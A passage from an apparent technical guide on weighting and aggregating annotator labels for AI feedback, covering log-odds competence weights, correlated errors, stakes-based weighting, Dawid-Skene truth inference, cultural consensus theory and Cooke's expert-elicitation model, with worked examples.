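So an annotator who gets three answers out of three right receives the same weight as one whose competence is known to be 0.8. If the developer has good reason to expect competence of around 0.6, she might set α to 6 and β to 4, and the same perfect record then gives a weight of only 0.81. The less an annotator has been tested, the closer the weight stays to what the developer expected beforehand.

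A developer who doesn't want to commit to an expectation has no rule that is best for every p. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated p minus one half. It never becomes infinite, but it undervalues real experts. An annotator with an estimated p of 0.99 gets 4.9 times the weight of one with 0.6, compared with 11.3 times under the log-odds rule.

Another safeguard is to cap the weights. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) studies weights that stay between 1 and a fixed ceiling and include random measurement error, and concludes that even these can correct almost any pattern of incompetence among voters. A minimum weight of 1 also ensures that nobody loses a vote because of a bad estimate.

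Weights based on rough estimates of competence can work almost as well as the best weights. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five experts whose competences, or chances of being right, are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The best rule lets the last expert decide alone and is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 82% of the time. The paper then has the weights set by a judge who is right only 60% of the time and who estimates each expert's competence as the chance that the expert agrees with the judge. These estimates are all close to 0.5, and even the best expert's is just 0.58. The weighted vote is still right 89.8% of the time, because the judge ranks the experts correctly and gives the best one much more weight than the others.

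That result should reassure developers who worry about setting the weights precisely. But the judge's tiny weights would understate the confidence of the pooled answer, making a nearly certain verdict look close.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule has two standard assumptions, even starting odds and independent errors. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as truly restrictive, because developers can easily estimate the starting odds from data. Independence often fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, because people who never talk to one another can still make the same mistake if they saw the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Annotators share guidelines and training, and they often see the same first page of search results.

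Strnad shows how much accuracy a weighted vote can lose when it treats copied judgments as independent. In his example, 3,000 voters are each right 52.5% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.1, and one better voter is right 73.1% of the time and has a weight of 1. If everyone's errors are independent, the weighted vote is right 99.7% of the time. Now suppose the 3,000 all copy one post on the internet. Together they know no more than a single weak voter, so they deserve a combined weight of 0.1, and the better voter should decide, with 73.1% accuracy. If the developer keeps weighting them as 3,000 separate people, they outweigh the better voter by 300 to 1 and accuracy drops to 52.5%. Even eleven voters copying the post would outweigh the better voter.

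Strnad's remedy is to weight independent pieces of information instead of people. Shapley and Grofman suggest a practical approximation: put annotators who make related errors into blocs, find the best way for each bloc to reach a verdict, and weight the bloc as if it were one voter. Suppose four lay annotators all rely on the same leaflet, which is right 70% of the time. As one bloc they get a weight of 0.85, but if they were counted as four independent people they would get 3.39, enough to overrule the pharmacist's 2.94. Likewise, ten verdicts from one AI judge can average out its random slips, but all ten share whatever the model has learned wrongly.

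Errors can also depend on one another in stranger ways. Shapley and Grofman describe a trio in which one unidentified member is certain to be wrong, so any unanimous answer must be false. They then combine three such trios into a group of nine, with each person's overall accuracy set at 0.6. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time, but taking a majority within each trio and then a majority of the trios raises this to 90.5%. Since all nine people have the same accuracy, the gain comes entirely from knowing how their errors are related.

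Developers could also ask annotators how sure they are instead of estimating p. Dietrich proves that if people report probabilities, a group can in principle pool them by adding up ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is each person's reported probability that the answer is yes. This method needs no separate competence scores, but the errors must still be independent and the developer must be able to trust the reported probabilities. That trust is hard to justify because confidence is a poor guide to competence.

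### Weighting by stakes

Where interests conflict, the starting point is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes. They define interests broadly, as human flourishing, so stakes include more than money. The principle gives some power to everyone with a stake and none to anyone else. Under it, a hired annotator who will never use a medical chatbot or be affected by it should have no vote of her own on what its users would prefer, though she may still provide useful evidence about facts.

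They support the principle with a theorem about voting. Let I(x) measure how well option x serves a person's interests. In a vote between options x and y, that person's weight is

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can give priority to people who are badly off. If f leaves the numbers unchanged, the weight is just the size of the person's gain or loss. If f is a square root, a poor person's move from 1 unit to 4 counts as much as a rich person's move from 81 to 100, since each raises the square root by 1.

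According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total of f(I). This is because people who gain from an option vote for it with weights equal to their gains, and people who lose vote against it with weights equal to their losses, so an option wins exactly when the total gains exceed the total losses. In the invented version of the Pell Grant example, weighting by stakes turns the 80 to 20 vote for dropping the information into a 400 to 80 vote against it, since each of the 20 students who lose has 20 units at stake.

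A developer who can measure stakes this precisely still needs a vote to find the best option. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that stakes show how much a choice matters to someone but not which option is better for them. For example, a developer may know that the timing of a medicine matters a lot to night-shift workers without knowing whether they would rather take it before or after work.

Since strong feelings alone earn no extra weight, preference strength can't be used as a measure of stakes, and measuring stakes well is a separate problem. Stakes also have to be assessed separately for each pair of options. Someone might have a great deal at stake between A and B but hardly anything between B and C. Giving her a medium weight for all three pairs would misrepresent her stakes in every comparison.

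### When people may misjudge their own interests

The theorem assumes that people vote for what is good for them, but the patient picked the easy instructions even though they gave twice the right dose. A useful weight should therefore depend on both how much she has at stake and how likely she is to recognise the better option.

Call her stake s, so that one option is better for her than the other by s units. Before she chooses, assume that each option is equally likely to be the better one. She picks the right one with probability p. If she votes for A, then A gains her s units with probability p and costs her s units with probability 1 − p. On average, choosing A is worth

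ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1)

to her. Adding these amounts for everyone who votes for A, and subtracting them for everyone who votes for B, gives the expected total benefit of choosing A. Her weight is therefore s(2p − 1). If she always knows what is good for her, the weight is s, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose. If she is guessing, it is 0, because her vote contains no information about her interests, however large they are.

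Near p = 0.5, ln(p/(1 − p)) is about twice 2p − 1, so the two formulas give nearly the same relative weights to weak judges with equal stakes. As p approaches 1, however, the log-odds weight grows without limit, because one person who is never wrong can settle a factual question for everybody. The weight s(2p − 1) never exceeds s, because a person who judges their own interests perfectly still gives the developer no information about anyone else's.

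The assumption in that last step is sometimes false. Five patients with the same illness may all benefit from the same answer, in which case each patient's vote is also evidence about which answer is better for the other four. The developer should then pool their judgments with the log-odds rule and multiply the result by their combined stakes. If five people with p = 0.6 and s = 4 certainly share the same interest, make independent errors and all vote for A, the probability that A is better for them is 88%, and choosing it is worth 15.3 units on average. Treating their interests as unrelated gives only 4.0.

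The formula is also open to the moral objection that it gives less power to people who are poor judges of their own interests, who may be the people others already ignore. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept reduced power for those below a threshold of competence, such as young children, with trustees exercising the rest of their share. They would treat everyone above the threshold alike, because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank adults and a low ranking would be humiliating. A developer who agrees can use the same p for everybody, so that the factor 2p − 1 has no effect on who wins and only stakes matter.

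A low p is a better reason to explain the options than to discount the vote. If a clearer description raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected benefit of following a person's choice triples from 0.2s to 0.6s.

### One specialist and five lay people

A specialist has competence 0.9 and a stake of 1. Five lay people each have competence 0.6 and a stake of 4. The specialist votes for A and all five lay people vote for B.

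| What they are judging | Weight of the specialist | Weight of each lay person | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fact | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 | ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 | 2.20 to 2.03 | A |
| Their own interests | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 to 4.0 | B |

On the shared fact, the specialist narrowly outweighs the five lay people. The probability that she is right is 54%, and a sixth lay person on the other side would reverse the result. On the lay people's own interests, their larger stakes exactly offset their weaker judgment, so each of them counts as much as the specialist and together they outweigh her five to one.

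No single weight per person can produce both results, even if it averages the two kinds of weight. The specialist needs more than five times the weight of a lay person to win on the fact, but she must have less than five times that weight for the lay people to win on their interests.

Multiplying each log-odds weight by the person's stake doesn't work either. The lay people would win the question of fact by 8.1 to 2.2, and the developer would choose the less probable answer, because having a larger stake doesn't make someone more likely to be right. People with a large stake in a dose have the strongest reason to want the most accurate judgment of it. The developer should use their stakes to set the threshold for how sure to be before approving the dose.

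Even a purely epistemic weight has to be specific to both the person and the question. The pharmacist should get a weight of 2.94 on doses but only 0.41 on whether strangers will understand a leaflet, where her competence is 0.6. A developer who stores one weight for her will be wrong by a factor of up to seven.

### Questions that mix fact and interest

Many choices depend on both what will happen and how much it matters to the people affected. The developer can make such choices in two stages. First, she pools judgments about what will happen, weighting each by the annotator's competence, to get a probability for each outcome. Then she adds up how much each outcome would matter to everyone affected, multiplies each total by that outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the better result.

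Suppose answer A recommends an allergy tablet that works well but might make people drowsy the next morning, and answer B recommends a weaker tablet that doesn't cause drowsiness. Two pharmacists, each with competence 0.9, judge that the stronger tablet won't cause drowsiness, and three other annotators, each with competence 0.6, judge that it will. If their errors are independent and the prior odds are even, the odds are 24 to 1 against drowsiness, so its probability is 4%.

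Ten people will follow the advice. If the stronger tablet doesn't cause drowsiness, each of them is 1 unit better off with A. If it does, the benefit and the sleepiness cancel out for those who don't drive, while each driver is 50 units worse off.

| Who follows the advice | Total if no drowsiness (96%) | Total if drowsiness (4%) | Expected advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers, eight others | +10 | −100 | +5.6 |
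| Six drivers, four others | +10 | −300 | −2.4 |

A is better with two drivers and B with six, although the probability of drowsiness is 4% in both cases. The pharmacists had most of the influence over that probability but none over how bad drowsiness would be for a driver.

Combining the stages can lead to the wrong tablet for either group. If the developer let the five annotators vote directly on A or B and weighted their votes by competence, the pharmacists would probably choose A because they don't expect drowsiness, and A would win even for the group with six drivers. If she counted the five judgments equally and read the three-to-two split as a 60% chance of drowsiness, A would look 56 units worse than B for the group with two drivers, and the whole group would get the weaker tablet because of an unlikely danger.

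Brighouse and Fleurbaey come close to endorsing this division of labour. They reject schemes like Mill's that give experts extra votes, because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. But they allow that better-informed people might have more power when everyone has the same interests and the only question is what is true. When interests diverge, they want experts to exert their extra influence through discussion, by giving voters persuasive reasons.

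Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with letting people vote according to their own beliefs when those beliefs conflict but are all reasonably informed. The two-stage rule differs somewhat from this view because it applies the experts' probability to everyone, including drivers who have heard the pharmacists' reasons and still don't believe them. A developer who shares Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view could tell users the pooled probability and then ask which answer they want, though this would let some of them choose based on a mistaken view of the risk.

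The rule also depends on people being able to judge the parts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar choice between voting on the premises of an argument and voting on its conclusion. Roughly, people are more likely to find the truth by voting on whichever of these they are good at judging. An experienced nurse may see that an answer will harm a patient without being able to estimate the probability of any particular side effect. If her overall verdicts are more accurate than the calculation on test items, the developer should treat them as judgments of fact and weight them by how often she is right.

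## Estimating annotators' accuracy without an answer key

The log-odds rule needs each annotator's competence, but developers usually collect labels because they don't have the right answers. They can often estimate competence from the labels alone, which is called truth inference. It works because people who are usually right tend to agree with one another, while independent mistakes are scattered. However, people can also agree because they share a mistake or a taste, and then the same calculation can give the best annotators the worst scores.

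### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose three annotators answer the same yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and each is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. Two of them, with competences p and q, agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 86% of the questions, the first and third on 72.5%, and the second and third on 70%. With a as the agreement rate, the values of 2a − 1 are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.81, which is the square of 2p − 1 for the first annotator. So 2p − 1 is 0.9, and her competence p is 0.95. The same method gives 0.90 for the second annotator and 0.75 for the third, all without the developer looking up any answers.

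Two annotators wouldn't be enough, because many pairs of competences produce the same rate of agreement. Even with three, the square root can also be −0.9, which gives competences of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 and reverses every correct answer. The labels fit both solutions equally well, so the developer has to assume that annotators are mostly right. Programs usually do this by starting from the majority vote. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), a reversed solution is likely only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

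### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known method of truth inference dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene wanted to combine doctors' diagnoses. It drops the assumption that annotators are equally accurate on both answers. The model has three parts:

1. Each item has a true label that nobody observes. A number π_k gives the share of items whose true label is k.
2. Each annotator has an error table, also called a confusion matrix, with the probability of each answer for each true label. One annotator might say yes to 80% of the items where yes is right and to 30% of those where it is wrong.
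3. Once the true label is fixed, annotators' answers are independent of one another.

If the developer knew the error tables, she could use Bayes' rule to find the true labels. The probability that an item's true label is k would be proportional to

π_k × e_1(k) × e_2(k) × e_3(k) × …

where e_j(k) is the probability, from annotator j's table, of the answer j actually gave if the truth is k. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that this amounts to a weighted vote. Conversely, if she knew the true labels, she could fill in the error tables by counting.

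She knows neither the true labels nor the error tables, so she alternates between estimating each, a method called expectation-maximization. She starts by guessing the true labels and uses the guesses to fill in the error tables. She then uses the tables to calculate a probability for each label, and fills in the tables again, counting an item with a 70% chance of being a yes as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. She repeats these last two steps until the numbers hardly change.

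### Two rounds by hand

Five annotators check the doses in eight chatbot answers. The question is "Is this dose correct?" The first four doses are correct and the last four are wrong, but the developer doesn't know that. The last two columns give the probability of "yes" after each round of the loop.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dora | Emil | Majority | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
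| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 97% | 96% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 97% | 96% |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 97% | 96% |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 99% | 98% |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 8% | 8% |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | yes | no | 8% | 8% |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 55% | 34% |

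Majority vote gets seven of the eight answers right. The exception is answer 8, where annotators approved a wrong dose by three votes to two.

The loop begins with the majority's verdicts, which are yes for five answers (1 to 4 and 8) and no for the other three. Ana said yes to four of the five answers the majority approved and none of the three it rejected. Because there are so few items, the developer adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each row of the error table, as with the test records earlier. Ana's rates of saying yes become 5/7 (71%) for approved answers and 1/5 (20%) for rejected ones. Carl also said yes to four of the approved answers, but he said yes to one of the rejected ones too, so his rates are 71% and 2/5 (40%). By symmetry, Ben has the same rates as Ana, and Dora and Emil have the same rates as Carl.

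On answer 8, Ana and Ben said no and the others said yes. If the dose is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.286² × 0.714³, or 0.030. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.8² × 0.4³, or 0.041. The votes favour "wrong", but the starting odds are 5 to 3 in favour of "correct", because the majority approved five of the eight doses. Combining the votes with the starting odds gives odds of 1.21 to 1 that the dose is correct, which is a probability of 55%.

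In the second round, answer 8 counts as only 0.55 of a yes, and the error tables change accordingly.

| Annotator | Yes to a correct dose, round 1 | Yes to a wrong dose, round 1 | Yes to a correct dose, round 2 | Yes to a wrong dose, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 71% | 20% | 73% | 21% |
| Carl, Dora, Emil | 71% | 40% | 68% | 46% |

With these rates, the votes on answer 8 have a probability of 0.023 if the dose is correct and 0.061 if it is wrong. The starting odds have also fallen to 1.41 to 1. The probability that the dose is correct drops to 34%, so the verdict changes to "wrong", which is the true label. A third round lowers the probability to 24%.

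The second round also estimates each person's accuracy, at about 76% for Ana and Ben and 62% for the other three. Ana and Ben actually scored 100% on the eight items, and the others scored 62.5%. The imaginary answers lower Ana and Ben's estimates, which is appropriate with so few items, but the ranking is still correct.

Majority vote decides answer 8 using only the votes on that answer. The loop also uses the votes on the other seven answers, where Ana and Ben always agreed with the majority and Carl, Dora and Emil each disagreed with it twice.

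### Difficult items and careless annotators

Dawid–Skene assumes that an annotator is as likely to get one item right as any other with the same true label. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, also estimates how easy each item is. The probability that an annotator gets an item right is

1/(1 + exp(−ability × ease))

An annotator with an ability of 1 gets an item with an ease of 2 right 88% of the time and an item with an ease of 0.2 only 55% of the time. Getting an easy item wrong therefore lowers the estimate of her ability much more than getting a hard one wrong.

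In GLAD, a hard item makes able annotators guess, but it never makes them more likely to be wrong than right. Item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, allow for items that able annotators usually get wrong. The simplest replaces ability × ease with ability minus difficulty, so an annotator with an ability of 1 who faces an item with a difficulty of 3 is right only 12% of the time. This suits trick questions better, such as one about a dose that looks right unless the annotator remembers that the patient has weak kidneys.

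MACE (Hovy et al., 2013) is designed to identify annotators who aren't doing the task at all. It assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and answers out of habit, and it estimates how often each annotator gives the true label. Suppose nine doses in ten are correct and one annotator always clicks "yes". He is right 90% of the time, but his labels contain no information, and MACE can detect this. Dawid–Skene can too, because its error table for him would show that he says yes equally often to correct and wrong doses. A model with a single accuracy figure per person could rate him as an expert.

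### When these methods beat majority vote

If annotators are all about equally good, a developer may gain nothing from truth inference. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when majority vote is as accurate as the best possible rule. For yes-or-no questions and annotators with the same error rate, majority vote is optimal exactly when the share of items for which the rarer answer is correct is larger than the error rate. If annotators err 20% of the time, "wrong dose" would have to be the right answer for more than 20% of the items.

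If only 10% of the doses are wrong, majority vote rejects too many correct ones. When two out of three annotators reject a dose, the three votes together count 4 to 1 against it, but the odds before the vote were 9 to 1 in its favour, so it is still 69% likely to be correct.

The loss can be much larger if annotators are better at recognising one answer than the other. In one of the paper's simulations, nine in ten items were of one kind, and annotators recognised the common kind 60% of the time and the rare kind 90%. Majority vote was right on 67.8% of items, Dawid–Skene on 83.1%, and the best possible rule on 91.5%.

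Real annotators are messier. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, ran 17 methods on five sets of labels from paid online workers. On the four sets with categories, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and GLAD had these accuracies:

| Task | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two products the same? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
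| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| How relevant is this document? | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| What age rating does this website need? | 8.4 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

No method was best on every task. Dawid–Skene did well on the products because its error tables capture lopsided errors, which a single accuracy figure can't. Workers needed only one visible difference to tell that two products were different, but had to check every feature to confirm that they were the same. GLAD's estimates of difficulty added little, and it took almost 100 minutes on the documents, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid–Skene. The fifth task asked for a number rather than a category, and there a plain average beat every method that weighted the workers.

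Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, found that most truth-inference models did worse than majority vote across ten real datasets, and that methods with error tables had lower average accuracy. They argue that earlier tests favoured complicated models by using three or fewer labels per item, or many bad workers. In practice, developers often collect five or more labels and screen their workers first.

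The results were probably poor because error tables need a lot of data. With four possible answers, each annotator's table has twelve separate numbers to estimate, but Zheng and colleagues found that most workers label only a few items. Li and colleagues' method uses a simpler measure of reliability and gives every annotator a weight of at least 1. It was the only method in their tests that beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin.

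But the number of labels can't fully explain this, since Dawid–Skene gained almost three points on tweets that had 20 labels each. The most recent comparison, by Wullschleger and colleagues, suggests that the mix of annotators and the kind of mistakes they make also matter. Item response models came first on four of six datasets, though by small margins. On photographs with about 51 labels each, majority vote was already right 99.2% of the time, which left little to gain. On pictures of animals that resemble other species, it was right 80.8% of the time, and models that recorded which species each annotator confused did clearly better. The advantage over majority vote grew as the researchers replaced more of the annotators' labels with random ones.

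They fitted each model twice, once from the labels alone and once with the true answers. On five of the six datasets, the two versions gave closely matching estimates of annotators' ability, which is their most useful result for someone setting weights. The estimates of item difficulty matched less well.

All of this assumes that the items are of one kind. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item where majority vote does better than Dawid–Skene, which puts most of its weight on people who are expert in only one type and then mislabels the other. A developer should therefore fit a separate model for each kind of question, such as questions about doses and questions about clarity.

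It takes little work to run both majority vote and Dawid–Skene and then have an expert check the items on which they differ. In the small table, the two methods differ on one dose out of eight.

### Annotators who share a mistake

Dawid–Skene's third assumption, that annotators make errors independently, is the most dangerous. Suppose Carl, Dora and Emil all look up the doses in the same outdated leaflet, which is wrong about answers 1, 5 and 8. All three now give the answers in Carl's column. They outvote Ana and Ben, so the majority is wrong about those three answers too.

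When the developer fills in the first error tables, Carl, Dora and Emil match the majority on all eight answers, while Ana and Ben match it on only five. After one round, the estimated probability that the dose in answer 8 is correct has risen to 98.5%. The method has reversed the true ranking, since Ana and Ben are right on all eight answers and the others on only five. Majority vote makes the same three mistakes, but it doesn't also rate the annotators with the leaflet as the best.

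*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports this reversal in a test of 13 AI agents on 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The agents ran on only five underlying models. Six used the same weak model and were right 43 to 49% of the time, while four used a stronger one and were right 76 to 83% of the time. Because the weak group was the largest, Dawid–Skene treated agreement with it as a sign of accuracy. Its estimates had a correlation of −0.62 with the agents' true accuracy, where −1 means a perfectly reversed ranking. Dawid–Skene got 50.0% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for majority vote, and its answers matched the weak group's most common answer on 98.8% of the questions.

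The method itself was not broken. On simulated data from 13 independent agents, it was right 99.2% of the time and majority vote 97.8%.

Berti-Equille's remedy is to have related agents share a vote, much like Shapley and Grofman's blocs, so six agents that run on the same model count as a sixth of a vote each. If the developer doesn't know which agents are related, she can group those that give the same answer unusually often. With groups found this way, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy rose to +0.94, and the share of correct answers rose to 71.6%. The method achieved both without using any correct answers. In a larger test with 10,000 questions, where the agents were closer in accuracy, the correlation was lower, at 0.68, but conventional estimates still correlated negatively with true accuracy.

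Without an answer key, looking for agents that make the same mistakes is not a reliable way to tell related agents from good ones, which agree simply by being right. The developer can only identify mistakes by comparing answers with the current verdict. If the related agents are the majority, they determine that verdict and seem to make no mistakes. Berti-Equille tried looking for shared mistakes, and it failed.

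Sharing votes can also reduce accuracy. In Berti-Equille's tests on random smaller pools of agents on MMLU, sharing votes beat majority vote in 98% of the pools where the largest group was less accurate than the others. It lost in 84% of the pools where the largest group was the most accurate, because it threw away good votes. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that might distinguish these cases without an answer key, but neither did better than guessing over all four benchmarks. Looking up a few answers helped far more. Picking the agent with the best score on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, which is a strong argument for using at least some test items.

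These results matter most for AI feedback, where a developer can easily create a dozen judges from one model. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends combining eleven language models by majority vote, citing earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid–Skene and GLAD when there were 10 to 20 good annotators. This avoids the reversed scores, but related models can still outvote the others. The effect should usually be weaker with human annotators, who are rarely so similar, but the developer can still ask them what sources they used.

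The developer can also detect a problem from the labels alone. In the version with the leaflet, Ana and Ben each seem to be right on five of the eight answers. Two independent people with that accuracy would agree with each other only 53% of the time, but Ana and Ben agree on all eight answers, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. So the model is almost certainly wrong about them. Their agreement doesn't show who is right about the doses, so the developer needs to look some of them up.

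### When the truth is what a community believes

Cultural consensus theory applies truth inference to community standards, such as whether people in Glasgow find a word offensive. The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for fieldworkers who want to learn a culture's beliefs but don't know who knows them best.

A researcher asks a group of people questions on one topic without letting them confer. She measures how often each pair agrees, corrects for lucky guesses, and works out each person's competence much as in the example with three annotators. She then gives more competent people more weight when estimating the community's answers. The theory usually defines competence as the share of answers a person knows rather than guesses. For yes-or-no questions this is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the person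 answers correctly, so a competence of 0.5 means being right 75% of the time.

The method needs few people. Even if their average score is only 0.5, about 29 are enough to classify 95% of the questions correctly with 99.9% confidence. A developer could learn a good deal about a small community's standards from 30 of its members, provided they share a set of beliefs.

The theory includes a test of that condition, in which the researcher checks whether a single pattern explains most of the agreement between people. By a common rule of thumb, the strongest pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next one, though newer work suggests requiring a larger ratio. Nobody should have a negative score. If the test fails, the group may contain two subcultures with different answers, and the researcher shouldn't average those answers together. Later versions of the theory can estimate a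 separate set of answers for each subculture.

Competence in this sense means knowing what a community believes, even if the belief is false. If most people in a town think antibiotics cure colds, a doctor who answers that they don't will get a low score. That score would be a reasonable measure of how well her answers reflect local opinion, but a bad way to weight her answers to medical questions.

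### When disagreement is a matter of taste

Now suppose the five annotators in the original table were answering a different question: "Would you like to get answers in this style?" Their labels are the same as before, so the loop produces the same numbers. Carl, Dora and Emil get an estimated accuracy of 62%, although each of them only reported what they like. The same calculation that caught a wrong dose earlier now produces a "no" for the style of answer 8, even though three of the five annotators want it.

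Suppose a sixth annotator, Fay, has exactly the opposite taste to Ana. She likes the styles of answers 5 to 8 and dislikes those of the first four. Four of the six annotators now want answer 8. But Fay disagreed with the majority on every other answer, so her "yes" counts as evidence for "no" in the first round. After that round, the estimated probability that answer 8 is a "yes" is 30%, compared with 55% without her.

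A minority whose members share a taste fares just as badly. In the version where Carl, Dora and Emil vote alike, they might like short answers while Ana and Ben like detailed ones. Ana and Ben then seem to be right on only five answers out of eight, and the loop reduces their influence further because they disagree with the larger group. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that the estimates of ability in their own work may be biased against annotators with valid minority views, and may reflect demographic differences. If a developer then uses the scores to choose whom to hire next, the minority will shrink with every round of labelling. Models for pairwise comparisons can have the same problem. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), for instance, estimates how attentive users are assuming that they all share the same average preference.

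A developer who sees a low score can use the following checks to find out what it means.

| Check | If the annotator is careless or mistaken | If the annotator has a different taste |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some questions a few weeks later | Careless annotators often change their answers | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Compare low scorers with one another | They agree about as often as their scores predict | Those with the same taste agree much more often |
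| Ask what most people would choose | Often guesses wrong | May guess right but still choose differently |
| Point out the fact that the annotator seems to have missed | Often changes the answer | Usually keeps the answer |
| Fit the model separately to each group of annotators | The groups mostly get the same verdicts | The groups get different verdicts |

No single check is enough. Someone who relies on an outdated leaflet will give the same wrong answers a month later and agree with everyone else who uses it, so under the first two checks these errors would look like a preference. Pointing out the correct dose should separate the two, since people who want accurate doses will generally stop relying on the leaflet, while people who like short answers will still like them. The second check also can't identify a preference held by only one annotator, such as Fay, so the developer would have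 to ask her directly.

If the checks show that the disagreement is about taste, better estimates of accuracy won't help, because there is no correct answer to estimate. The developer should keep the raw votes, report that three out of five people like the style of answer 8, and leave the competence scores out of the weights.

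## Testing and eliciting expertise directly

Agreement among annotators doesn't show that they are right, since they may all have read the same outdated leaflet. Developers can check accuracy with test items whose answers they already know. For yes-or-no labels, they count how many each annotator gets right and convert that accuracy into a log-odds weight. But experts often have to estimate quantities, such as how many patients in a hundred a medicine will make drowsy, and hardly anyone gives the exact number. A good expert gives a narrow range that usually contains it.

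### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of scoring such ranges in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used his "classical model" in studies of nuclear safety, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and a volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

For each test item, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many items. Her calibration score is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. Roughly, it is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would do at least this badly by luck. To get it, the analyst calculates

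2N × Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

where N is the number of items, s_i is the share of true values that fell in interval i and p_i is the share that should have. She then looks the result up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom.

The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges. It is

Σ p_i ln(p_i/u_i)

where u_i is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval i covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over everything plausible scores 0. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

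Suppose three pharmacists estimate how many patients in a hundred reported drowsiness in trials of ten medicines. The table shows each pharmacist's numbers for one medicine. Their ranges for the other nine are equally informative. The plausible range is 0 to 100.

| Pharmacist | Her three numbers | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
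| Gita | 30, 40, 50 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 78% |
| Hana | 20, 40, 70 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 21% |
| Iris | 38, 40, 42 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Iris has the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when she expected only one to. Her calibration score is so low that she would get almost no weight however informative her ranges were. Within one panel, calibration scores often vary by a factor of thousands and informativeness scores by much less, so calibration determines who gets meaningful weight and informativeness mostly ranks those people. Analysts usually also set a calibration cutoff and give everyone below it zero weight.

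The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, not of their numerical estimates. If one expert is sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider impossible. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a real case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights.

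### Do the weights beat equal weights?

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons used Cooke's own scoring formula on the same test items used to set the weights. A fair comparison has to score the forecasts on items not used to set the weights.

Robert Clemen tried this by removing one item at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing item. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they extended the method to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

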